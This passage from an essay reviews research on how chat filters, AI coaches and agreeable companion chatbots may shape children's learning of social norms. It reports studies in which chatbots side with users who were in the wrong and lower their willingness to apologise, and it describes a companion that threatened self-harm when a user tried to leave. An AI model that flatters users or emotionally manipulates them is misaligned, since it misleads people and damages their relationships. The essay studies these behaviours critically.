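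KQED reports that Max Eden, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the US Congress that researchers had "oversold" these programmes on the strength of many poor studies. Christina Cipriano, the Yale psychologist who led the 424-study analysis, replied that she had looked for unpublished studies with negative results and had made all the data public. Her reply answers the suspicion that she left out failures, but it does not address the quality of the studies, which pooling cannot improve. Wigelsworth, Verity and colleagues add that the reviews also vary in quality.

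The programmes probably still have a small average benefit, since analyses with quite different methods keep finding one. The cause of that benefit is much less clear. Durlak and colleagues could not identify which features of a programme, or which kinds of pupil, led to better results, so a company that wanted a chatbot to produce the same benefit would not know which features to copy.

### The mentoring trial

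The best evidence that an adult can change how a child treats others comes from a German programme that pairs primary-school children with volunteer mentors, usually university students, for up to a year. Each pair spends about one afternoon a week together, with little formal teaching. They might cook, go to the zoo or just talk.

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, studied 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with a low income, little education or a single parent. They offered a mentor for a child of about eight to 212 of these families, chosen at random. Afterwards they measured how many tokens, exchangeable for toys, the children gave to children they didn't know in Dictator Games. They also asked the children how much they trusted people, and the mothers how kind and helpful the children were in everyday life.

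On the three measures combined, the children offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations above the control group, and two years later they were still 0.22 ahead. All the children became more generous and trusting over those two years, by about 0.44 standard deviations, so the lasting benefit equalled roughly a year of ordinary development. A quarter of the families offered a mentor never got one, and Kosse and colleagues estimate that the initial effect on children who did was 0.40 standard deviations.

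Random assignment and a two-year follow-up make this evidence much stronger than the parenting research. It is weaker on everyday behaviour, because the mothers' ratings, taken alone, did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Kosse and colleagues suggest that parents' reports are less accurate than games with real prizes. That may be true, but giving toys to a stranger is also easier than apologising to a friend. The programme describes the mentors as "benevolent friends", and they did not work by setting limits or coaching children through quarrels. Their success supports the claim that children learn norms from adults, but adds little to the case for firm limits.

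### What this predicts for AI

If this view is right, Hannah should learn more from being told why her message was blocked than from seeing only a row of hash signs. She should learn faster still from a coach that steps in while she is angry. Roblox already claims that its feedback teaches players the rules.

Software could offer such coaching far more often than adults do. The preschool teachers described earlier stepped into fewer than a third of conflicts and seldom mediated, and Siddiqui and Ross found that untrained mothers rarely mediated either. A program, or a robot like those researchers have already tried as mediators, could ask Hannah what she wants from Joe every time they quarrel, because it doesn't get tired.

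Researchers could test whether explanations help by comparing two versions of a game, one that blocks insults and one that also tells the sender how the other player might feel. After some months, they would switch off the filter in both. If the children who got explanations then insulted each other as often as the children who didn't, the software's explanations would have failed, even if the chat had been polite while the filter was on.

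### From a trusted adult to a machine

The mentoring trial gives some idea of what an AI would have to replace. Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40% of the effect to the child's closeness to an unusually generous and trusting adult, and another 20% to more time spent on activities such as conversation and games. These shares are rough because they assume that no unmeasured factor was related to those two changes. A chatbot can supply conversation, but it is harder to see how it could set an example of generosity, because it makes no sacrifice like the free afternoons a mentor gives up.

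Familiarity seems to matter in schools too. The 424-study analysis found better results when teachers ran the programme than when other school professionals did. This may be because pupils know their teachers, or because teachers can remind them of the lesson all day.

Still, children can pick up norms from people they have never met. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which children from six societies watched a video of a local adult. The children shared more when the adult said that sharing was right, an effect that first appeared between the ages of six and eight.

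Schroeder and colleagues showed 99 American children aged 9 to 11 a slideshow of an invented neighbourhood. Some saw people queuing and picking up litter, while others saw them pushing in and dropping it. The children then had to divide 13 quarters with a child who lived there. Those who had seen the bad behaviour typically gave five, and the others gave six. They had only looked at pictures, so children don't always need a quarrel of their own to learn what is normal somewhere. But when the same children could help the researchers afterwards, how much they helped depended on the norms of their own neighbourhoods rather than the invented one. By the same logic, a game full of polite messages might teach Hannah only how people talk in that game.

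A machine may therefore be able to tell children about a norm without giving them what a mentor gives. Induction looks like the easiest method for software to use, because it depends on Joe's feelings and the software needs none of its own. A companion that told Hannah "You've made me sad" would be guilt-tripping her as a parent might, and the sadness wouldn't be real. Blocking also makes induction harder, because a parent can point to Joe, who has gone quiet, while a filter that has stopped the message can only describe how he might have felt. It is an open question whether children learn as much from an imagined hurt as from a real one.

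### Support that ends and filters that don't

The mentors left after about nine months on average, and the mothers' training was meant to leave decisions to the children. In both cases researchers could check what the children did after the help stopped. A chat filter normally stays on. It may block the same word on Hannah's first day and three years later, whether or not she would still have sent it. The filter is therefore a limit in Baumrind's sense but not guided practice in Vygotsky's.

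A defender of filters could reply that some limits should never end, just as parents never lift the ban on hitting and adults still live under laws. Parents keep that ban but gradually supervise less, so the child has the chance to hit someone and decides not to. A game could similarly replace the block with a warning, starting with friends who have known each other for a while, and later drop the warning too. It could keep blocking threats and messages from strangers, where protecting the other child matters more than giving the sender practice.

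## The case that an AI which never objects is the greater risk

A chat filter at least objects to Hannah's insult, if only by replacing it with hash signs. Suppose she closes the game instead and tells a companion chatbot what she called Joe, and it replies that she was right to stand up for herself. The chatbot has approved of both the insult and her leaving, though it hasn't stopped her from doing anything. On a third view of AI mediation, this approval is worse for norm learning than a filter, because children learn how to treat people partly by finding out what people won't put up with.

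This view is compatible with both earlier views. Hannah could learn from Joe's anger or from a good coach that she went too far, but not from an agreeable chatbot.

### Contingent feedback

In *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, Compton and Nagendran (2026) base the argument on B. F. Skinner's behavioural psychology, which holds that people learn from the consequences of what they do. A child can learn from a response only if it varies with her behaviour. Compton and Nagendran object to approval that comes whatever the child does, but not to warmth, since a friend can sympathise with Hannah's anger and still tell her that the insult was unfair.

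Their example is a user who tells an AI only that it didn't do a good job. An agreeable system apologises and thanks the user. A contingent one might say that the criticism is hard to act on and ask what went wrong, as a colleague would. Constant approval also hides success. If Hannah gets the same praise for a grudging apology as for a good one, she can't tell which worked.

The paper is an argument and reports no experiment, but its central idea is easy to make exact. Psychologists who study learning usually measure contingency as the difference between two probabilities:

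*contingency = P(approval after a kind act) − P(approval after an unkind act)*

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measure works.

| Who responds to Hannah | Approval after a kind act | Approval after an unkind act | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| An agreeable companion | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| A harsh critic | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joe, when software silently rewrites her insults | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

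The companion approves of Hannah more often than the friend does, but she can learn almost nothing from its approval. A researcher would need roughly 2,200 examples of each kind of act to reliably detect the small difference in the companion's responses, but only a handful to detect the difference in the friend's. She can learn just as little from the critic's constant disapproval.

Joe's row shows that a constraint can have the same effect as a flatterer. He still reacts to the words he receives, but the software has made them all polite, so Hannah can learn almost nothing about her original message from his reactions.

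The measure ignores what the approval depends on. A filter that blocked every insult and delivered every kind message would score very well, since no insult could ever win Joe's approval. Contingency makes learning possible but doesn't ensure that the child learns the right thing, so Hannah might still learn only which words to avoid.

### How training on human approval produces agreement

Companies first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Most then adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to write replies that this second model scores highly.

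If a message like Hannah's came up during this training, raters might compare a reply that tells her Joe deserved it with one that asks how he might have felt. According to Compton and Nagendran, raters often judge which reply is more helpful, polite or empathetic, and they have no particular reason to consider what will happen between the two children. The agreeable reply therefore tends to win. After many such comparisons, the chatbot has learned to avoid friction with the user, although nobody intended this. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a simulation of students who consult chatbots, notes that earlier research traced sycophancy at least partly to this kind of preference data.

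### Experiments with adults

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. When asked for everyday advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The study also tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

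"Never objects" overstates how agreeable the tested models were, since their rate of 51% is far below the 93% in the table. If the same models approved of, say, 90% of decent behaviour, their contingency would be about 0.39, which is lower than the friend's but well above zero. However, these were general-purpose models, some of which have since been replaced, and an app sold as a companion might agree more often.

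Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with an agreeable or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The agreeable replies reduced people's willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% in the first experiment, 21% in the second and 10% in the third. They also made people surer that they were in the right.

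The smallest effect came from the most realistic experiment, and all three percentages describe what people said they were willing to do. The letters that participants wrote to the other person are closer to behaviour. In them, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that a human had written the reply changed people's willingness to make amends.

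The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. They show that agreement and criticism lead to different results, but not whether agreement made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. Two of the researchers, Cheng and Lee, also worked on the earlier paper. The five studies had 3,075 participants, again American adults.

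In one of them, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (effect size 0.18). They were also more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). The second result would matter more for Hannah, because if she feels that she has dealt with a quarrel, she may never raise it with Joe.

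The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, many about doubtful decisions such as refusing to help someone. At the end, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This was a planned exploratory comparison, and the effect size was 0.20. Time spent with other people did not change. The statistical analysis suggested that people were less satisfied because the agreeable chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

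Ibrahim and colleagues tested with another 1,099 participants whether the agreeable chatbot had simply turned people against whoever they were arguing with. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other side.

This result makes the findings of Cheng and colleagues look less alarming. Much of the difference in their experiments may have come from criticism prompting people to apologise, and agreement may have done little harm by itself. The two papers measured different things, so this is only a possibility. Even if it is correct, Compton and Nagendran would still have a point, because an agreeable chatbot doesn't provide the benefit of criticism.

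The experiments are good evidence that an AI's agreement affects what adults say about their relationships after one conversation or a few weeks. The effects in the three-week study are small, and a 38-year-old has had decades of practice at apologising. A ten-year-old has had less, so she might be easier to influence, but she might also be harder to influence because she sees Joe at school every day, whether or not she considers the matter settled.

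### The argument for social friction

The wider argument is that children need some social friction, meaning disagreement, refusal and the effort of explaining oneself, all of which people usually try to avoid. The psychologist Anat Perry gave this argument its name in the title of a 2026 commentary in *Science*, "In defense of social friction". Samia Firmino, who researched more than 100 AI companions, warns in an interview with UNICEF's Steven Vosloo that unconditional acceptance can hinder skills such as negotiating and coping with frustration (*The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, 2025).

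Gray argues that children play fair because an unhappy playmate can leave. If so, an AI companion gives them no such reason, because it doesn't leave and stays just as friendly when a child interrupts it, insults it or ignores it for a week. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, report a related worry among experts that autistic teenagers might come to expect the same unlimited patience from people.

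Some companions do object when a user tries to leave. The same review describes a chatbot that threatened to harm itself when a user tried to end the conversation. Its disapproval depended on whether the user stayed, not on how the user behaved. A child who learned from that would learn to give in to emotional blackmail, or perhaps to use it.

Philosophers had a similar debate about robots before chatbots became common. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues, 2022) describes the fear that children will get into the habit of cruelty if they can hurt a robot that doesn't protest. It also reports the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that moral skill takes practice, with regular feedback and chances to learn from failure. An AI companion that never objects gives a child plenty of practice but no chance to fail.

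None of this establishes that companions are a greater risk than filters, and researchers have not yet compared the two directly. The best reason to think companions are riskier is that Hannah can take a quarrel from any part of her life to one, while a filter acts on messages in one game. But only about one child in ten regularly brings personal matters to a chatbot, and a filter affects everyone who types in a game that has one. Companions may well be the greater risk for a child who relies on them, even if filters have the larger total effect.

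### Research with children and teenagers

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned children an agreeable or a neutral chatbot and then measured how they treated other people. The closest study, Kim, Xie and Yang's *I am here for you* (2025), compared chatbots' tone. It showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke like a devoted friend and promised "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it was kind but reminded the student that AI has no feelings.

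Of the children who expressed a view, 67% preferred the devoted chatbot, 14% preferred the plainer one, and the rest liked both equally. Children felt closer to the devoted chatbot and trusted it more. Those who preferred it reported more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents reported worse family relationships.

Both chatbots encouraged the student to talk to the group, so the study tested warmth, not agreement. The children also read the conversations rather than taking part in them. The study is fairly good evidence that a devoted style appeals most to children who are already struggling, but it cannot show what happens to them afterwards. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, tone made no difference to adults' willingness to apologise. A devoted style may therefore matter mainly because it brings children back to a chatbot that also agrees with them.

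Other research with young people relies on what they or their parents say. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts on Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers. About 9% of the discussion in each group concerned AI taking the place of human contact. One teenager wrote, "I just don't interact with real people now." Some parents blamed the AI companion's agreeableness, since a parent might refuse a request and the companion never would. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so these accounts are weak evidence of how often it happens.

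There is even less long-term evidence. None of the 100 studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed followed young people over time, although the review covered mainly computing research and might have missed work by psychologists.

### Comfort for lonely children

One objection is that some children have no one like Joe to go back to. Constantinescu and colleagues review research in which robots eased loneliness among children in hospital. Saha and colleagues point out that some teenagers use AI companions because they are lonely or lack support, and that taking the companions away would leave them just as lonely.

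Evidence on whether AI companions provide lasting relief from loneliness is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a survey in which students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely later on but also became more anxious about dealing with people.

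A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Almost two-thirds of the sample did not take the second survey, and use was not randomly assigned, so the result could partly reflect who chose to answer or who was already withdrawing from other people.

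Even if companions comfort children, they don't need to agree with everything a child says to do it. Children in Kim and colleagues' study rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, and both chatbots sent the student back to the group. A companion could tell Hannah that anyone would be angry about losing a turn, and then ask whether Joe knows why she left.

### A place to rehearse

A second reply is that a child can practise on a machine without hurting anyone. Constantinescu and colleagues compare robots to imaginary friends, through which children exercise affection and moral imagination. They think robots could help in the same way, as long as designers don't make the robots return affection as if they were real friends.

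In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) built such a practice space for children aged 9 to 11. The child joins a group chat with two AI characters, Sagi and Reut. Sagi won't invite his friend Reut to his birthday party because it is for boys only, and Reut is hurt. A third character, Lilo, coaches the child with red, yellow and green lights that stand for stop, think and act. Sagi is designed to start out very stubborn and to soften after two or three constructive messages in a row, while aggressive messages leave him as stubborn as before.

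The researchers tried the system with 28 Israeli children for about 18 minutes each. The children's confidence that they could cope with unpleasant messages rose from 4.85 to 5.77 out of 7. Since there was no control group, some of the rise may have come from the attention or wanting to please the researcher. The strategies the children said they would use in a real conflict hardly changed. The study is weak evidence that the system improved their confidence, and it did not test whether they treated anyone better.

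The design also has a gap in cases like Hannah's. When a child writes an outright insult, the system marks it in red and doesn't send it to Sagi and Reut. Lilo explains the problem, but the child never sees the characters react to the insult, even though it couldn't hurt them.

Several children liked that talking to an AI had no consequences. One girl said that people on WhatsApp can hold a bad message against you a week later, whereas an AI won't judge you. Someone rehearsing a difficult conversation can benefit from this by trying three versions of a complaint before sending one to a friend, but it becomes a problem if she never sends one. Elbaum and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, in which adults who practised on an AI system called Rehearsal then used more cooperative strategies in an actual conflict than people who had only studied teaching materials.

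### Companions that disagree

The third reply is that agreeableness is a fault companies can fix. Ibrahim and colleagues produced an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot from the same model, mostly by changing its instructions. The neutral one took more work because the model tended to validate people even without instructions to agree, so they had to remove the approving language from its replies in a second step.

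Compton and Nagendran want more than neutrality, and propose a second model that predicts how another person is likely to react, for example by becoming defensive or more open, and uses that prediction to choose among possible replies. To train it, developers would need records of conversations that include how each person affected the other. Nobody has shown that this works. Compton and Nagendran themselves warn that the model could become too critical, mistake another culture's way of talking for rudeness, or teach users to please it instead of people.

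The chatbot has also heard only Hannah's side, so it can't know whether Joe cheated or lost count, and a confident defence of either of them might be wrong. It could ask Hannah what Joe said when she complained, and if she never gave him a chance to answer, suggest that she do so.

People may not choose such a chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 adults try all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mainly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. A company that makes its companion more honest therefore risks losing users to one that doesn't. Parents might choose somewhat differently for their children. In the study by Kim and colleagues, parents were twice as likely as children to prefer the plainer chatbot, but 53% still chose the devoted one.

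## Whether outside control stops children from adopting a rule

Suppose that after a year of using a filtered chat, Hannah no longer types insults. She may now think insults are unfair, or she may only have learned that the filter blocks them. Piaget would have expected her only to have learned what gets blocked, because he thought authority alone could produce obedience but not a sense of justice. Baumrind and Hoffman thought a firm rule could lead a child to agree with it, provided an adult explained it. Psychologists have studied this disagreement since the 1960s, almost always with rules set by parents or experimenters.

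### Degrees of accepting a rule

Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, treats obedience and agreement as the two ends of a scale. Deci and Ryan (2008) distinguish autonomous motivation, which means acting with a sense of choice, from controlled motivation, which means acting under outside pressure. They argue that the type of motivation generally matters more than the amount. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, add that people can make an outside demand their own to different degrees. The theory usually names four. Here is how each might sound if Hannah is angry with Joe but decides not to insult him:

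- *External regulation:* "I'd get banned."
- *Introjected regulation:* "I'd feel like a horrible person."
- *Identified regulation:* "It would hurt him, and I don't think that's fair."
- *Integrated regulation:* "I care about my friends, and this is part of how I treat them."

Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) define internalisation as turning outside regulation into inner regulation, so a child who obeys a rule only from guilt has already partly internalised it. Researchers usually test internalisation by leaving a child alone with a temptation. Guilt and agreement with the rule can both keep the child from giving in, so researchers can't tell from the result which one did.

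According to the theory, people move towards acceptance when their surroundings meet three psychological needs. *Autonomy* is the sense that one's actions are one's own, *competence* is feeling able to do what the situation requires, and *relatedness* is feeling close to other people. Howard, Slemp and Wang (2024) summarise the claim as being that satisfying these needs leads people to internalise the value of what they do. A teacher whom Hannah likes might meet all three by explaining what is wrong with name-calling and helping Hannah find her own words for a complaint that Joe will listen to.

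Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can willingly defer to an authority they trust. The theory therefore allows more scope than Piaget did for a child to accept an adult's rule as their own.

### The forbidden toy

If pressure keeps children from accepting a rule, a severe threat should lead to less acceptance than a mild one, even when both stop the behaviour. *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) tested a version of this idea with 22 children aged about four at the Harvard Preschool.

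An experimenter whom the children knew asked each child to rank five toys. He put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had to leave for a few minutes, and forbade the child to play with it. In the mild-threat condition, he said he would be annoyed if the child disobeyed. In the severe-threat condition, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby". Each child went through both conditions, about 45 days apart and in random order. The experimenter watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, and no child played with the forbidden toy under either threat. Then the children ranked the toys again.

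| What the experimenter did | Liked the toy less | No change | Liked it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a mild threat (22 children) | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Gave a severe threat (22 children) | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Took the toy away without a threat (11 children) | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The last row comes from a control session several weeks later with half of the children. Aronson and Carlsmith ran it to find out why so many children liked the toy more after the severe threat. The toy became about as popular when the experimenter just took it with him, which suggests that the threat was not the reason. He had drawn attention to the toy, and the children may also have grown bored with the other four. The mild threat made some children like the toy less despite this.

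Aronson and Carlsmith explained the result with cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and change one of them to feel better. Wanting a toy conflicts with not playing with it. A severe threat gives the child an excellent reason to leave the toy alone. A mild threat, that the experimenter would be annoyed, is a much weaker reason, so the child resolves the conflict by deciding that the toy isn't so good.

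Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, measured whether children still avoided a toy after the threat had gone, which is closer to keeping a rule than liking the toy less is. Children again resisted a very desirable toy under a mild or severe threat. Several weeks later, a woman who had supposedly come to give them tests left them alone with it. About 30% of the children who had heard the mild threat played with the toy, compared with most of those who had heard the severe one (almost 80%, by one later account).

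These children may have learned that they didn't want the toy, which is different from learning that they ought to leave it alone. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, an open textbook, describes a rival explanation called self-perception, in which people work out what they feel from what they do. A child might think, "I left it alone and nobody was really making me, so I can't have wanted it much." Neither explanation involves the child accepting a reason for the rule, and the experimenters hadn't given one.

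Freedman's experiment supports the original finding, but nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a large modern sample. The evidence that the change lasts is also weak. When Aronson and Carlsmith compared rankings 45 days later, they found a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the 11 children who had first heard the mild threat liked the toy less, compared with two of the 11 who had first heard the severe threat.

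A larger test of the theory behind the experiments had mixed results. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that 39 laboratories ran a standard dissonance experiment with nearly 4,900 people in 2024. As the theory predicts, students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees were more likely to change their opinion than students who wrote about something neutral. But students who could choose whether to write the essay changed their opinion no more than those who were told to write it. Many dissonance researchers had considered choice essential, so the result casts doubt on the explanation for the toy experiments, though it doesn't show that the children behaved differently from how Aronson, Carlsmith and Freedman reported.

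### Willing and grudging obedience

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska thought that earlier theorists had disagreed about obedience partly because they treated it as one thing. She distinguished *committed compliance*, in which a child takes up a parent's request eagerly, as if it were the child's own idea, from *situational compliance*, in which the child cooperates only while the parent keeps up the pressure.

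Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa, nearly all of them white, from 14 to 45 months of age. Mothers asked their children to tidy up many toys and forbade them to touch some very attractive toys on a shelf. A committed child might look at the shelf, say "no-no toys" and turn away. A child who was complying only situationally would stop touching the toys when told to, but soon hover around the shelf again.

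The researchers also observed each child alone, for eight minutes with the forbidden toys and, at the two later ages, for five minutes with tidying still to do. Of 24 correlations between committed compliance and keeping the mother's rules when alone, 12 were statistically significant, the largest at 0.43. None of the 24 correlations for situational compliance was significantly positive, and two were negative. Children who obeyed grudgingly at 14 months were slightly worse at staying away from the forbidden toys at 33 and 45 months.

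By 45 months, children showed committed compliance, meaning they obeyed willingly, in 85% of the observed intervals with the forbidden toys but in only 29% of those when they had been asked to tidy. Children who willingly obeyed the ban were no more likely to tidy willingly. If the same is true of older children, a chat filter, which enforces only bans, could lead Hannah to accept a ban on insults without making her any readier to apologise.

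Mothers who relied more on power tended to have children who complied less willingly. The link between committed compliance and good behaviour when alone remained after the researchers adjusted for mothers' use of power, but they did not adjust for children's impulse control in that analysis. Children with better impulse control also complied more willingly with the ban, so part of the link may reflect self-control rather than agreement with the mother.

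Kochanska and Aksan's *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* also found that toddlers' committed compliance, but not their situational compliance, predicted internalisation at preschool age. Kochanska's *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* tested, with 74 children at 56 months, whether this is because willingly obeying bans leads children to see themselves as good, and this view of themselves then guides their behaviour. The results fitted that explanation for boys but not for girls.

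A larger American study suggests that grudging obedience may be an early step towards accepting a rule. *From compliance to self-regulation*, which used data on 1,364 children, describes a progression from situational compliance to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. Defenders of limits can reasonably cite this as a sign that children often have to obey a rule before they agree with it. It is still unclear what moves children from obedience to agreement, and continued pressure alone may not be enough.

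### Controlling parents and difficult children

Research on parenting covers many more families, but it measures something less closely related to rule-keeping. Bradshaw and colleagues combined 238 studies, which included more than 126,000 participants in 38 countries. They compared autonomy support, such as giving reasons for limits and considering the child's point of view, with psychological control, such as threats, guilt and withdrawing affection.

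Autonomy support had a correlation of 0.30 with children's well-being. This means that about 60% of children whose parents were more supportive than average would have above-average well-being, where 50% would mean no link. Psychological control had a correlation of 0.26 with anxiety, depression and other negative feelings. Both links weakened somewhat, to 0.26 and 0.20, when the researchers accounted for supportive parents' tendency to be less controlling. Parents who stop making threats but don't also support their children's autonomy are therefore probably doing only part of what helps.

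Bradshaw and colleagues found no sign that either link depended on a country's individualism or its respect for hierarchy. This is good evidence against critics of self-determination theory who have argued that autonomy matters mainly in individualistic cultures. But almost half of the studies came from North America, and Africa, South America and Oceania had too few for separate estimates. There was also too little research on well-being in children under 12, the age group this question mostly concerns.

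The analysis has a more basic limit as evidence about norms, because a child's happiness or anxiety does not show whether the child follows rules. The parenting research described earlier is more relevant because it links harsh control to behaviour problems, but good behaviour does not show that children have adopted a rule, since they may behave well only to avoid punishment.

These correlations also don't show which came first, because about three-quarters of the studies measured parents and children only once. A difficult child may make a parent more controlling. An unhappy teenager may also describe ordinary parents as controlling. This second possibility is serious because the link between psychological control and ill-being was not statistically significant when outsiders, such as teachers or trained observers, rated the parenting.

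*Antecedents and Child Quality-of-Life Outcomes* notes that there is less research on why parents become controlling. In *Toddler Temperament, Parent Stress, and Autonomy Support*, Andreadakis, Laurin and colleagues (2020) surveyed 181 parents to examine one possible reason, that a difficult toddler puts parents under stress and stressed parents offer less autonomy support.

One way to reduce the problem is to account for how a child behaved at the start. *Parental autonomy-supportive practices and toddlers' rule internalization* (Laurin and Joussemet, 2017) observed 102 two-year-olds with a parent, and 85 of them again at three and a half. Among children who started out equally willing to comply, those with more autonomy-supportive parents became more willing over the next year and a half, and those with more controlling parents became less willing. This is better evidence than a single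 survey, and it measures something close to adopting a rule. But the researchers didn't assign parents to a style, and a toddler who was about to become more defiant might already have been harder to manage at two, which could have made the parent more controlling.

### Firm limits and pressure

Suppose a parent turns off the game after Hannah insults Joe. She loses the same evening of play whether the parent reminds her of the rule and the reason for it or says how ashamed they are of her. Bradshaw and colleagues would call the first approach behavioural control, meaning firm but fair rules and expectations, and the second psychological control.

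The evidence supports treating psychological control separately from setting limits. Psychological control is associated with worse outcomes in many countries, but nothing in the research suggests that children do better without limits. The children who showed committed compliance in Kochanska's research were obeying a ban. The toy experiments also fit this distinction, since even the mild condition included a clear prohibition, and the severe one combined the threat of losing the toys with shame and abandonment. Because Aronson and Carlsmith added all of these at once, their results can't show which of them made the difference.

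The distinction complicates Gray's argument that children learn fairness because playmates can quit. Psychological control includes *contingent regard*, which means giving or withholding affection according to how a child behaves, and "play fair or I'm leaving" seems similar. Gray could reply that Hannah learns something true about how she treated Joe when he leaves, and that she depends on him far less than on her mother. That seems right for most friendships, but a child with only one friend may give in to the pressure without learning anything about fairness.

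Compton and Nagendran's argument for contingent feedback needs a similar qualification. A companion that made its friendliness depend on Hannah's good behaviour would give more contingent feedback, but it would also be using one of the methods that self-determination theorists warn against.

### Where AI constraints fit

An AI warning that a message could hurt someone is closest to the mild threat, because Hannah can still send the message and has little to lose if she does. If she decides not to send it, she may later explain her choice to herself as not wanting to hurt Joe. A threat to close her account is closer to the severe threat, because the experimenter told a four-year-old that he would take his toys and never come back, which is much like a permanent ban.

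Coaching can support autonomy if it gives a reason and leaves the wording to Hannah. It can also become pressure, for example if the coach keeps prompting her until she gives a particular apology. Silent rewriting puts no noticeable pressure on her, but it also gives her no rule to adopt, because she doesn't know she has broken one.

Blocking is the hardest kind of control to classify, because it makes an act impossible instead of threatening punishment or giving a reason why the act is wrong. The nearest case in these studies is the control session in which Aronson and Carlsmith's experimenter carried the toy away, after which no child liked it less. That is weak evidence that removing an option doesn't reduce the wish for it, and the researchers measured only liking. They didn't test whether the children would obey a rule against touching the toy once it was back in the room.

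Both explanations of the toy experiments also suggest that a block would teach little. Under cognitive dissonance, Hannah doesn't need to justify to herself why she didn't insult Joe if the software made it impossible. Under self-perception, she can't infer that she didn't want to insult him, because the decision wasn't hers. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, which reports two experiments from the 1960s, found that a small incentive changed people's attitudes only when they were free to refuse. The 39-laboratory study makes it less certain that this freedom is necessary, so the prediction that a block would teach little is only plausible.

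A block could make the forbidden act more attractive. *Scarcity*, an online summary of work by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, describes a 1977 experiment in which two-year-old boys could easily reach one toy while another stood behind a clear plastic wall. When the wall was low enough to climb, they showed no preference, but when it was high they went for the toy behind it. Psychologists call this reactance, a wish to regain a lost freedom. Another experiment on unavailable objects found reactance in boys but not in girls, so it may not be a general response. A ten-year-old who tries six spellings of "stupid" to get past a filter may be reacting in a similar way, or may just enjoy the challenge.

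These experiments may not predict how a filter affects Hannah, because she meets the block hundreds of times, whereas the children in them lost a toy once. She might get out of the habit of typing insults without ever deciding to, and the change could last after the filter is removed. She may also take the block as a sign that other people disapprove of the word, but only if she thinks the filter reflects the views of a community whose opinion she cares about. Self-determination theory gives some reason for doubt, because a row of hash signs doesn't explain the rule, help her write a better message or give her a relationship with whoever made the rule.

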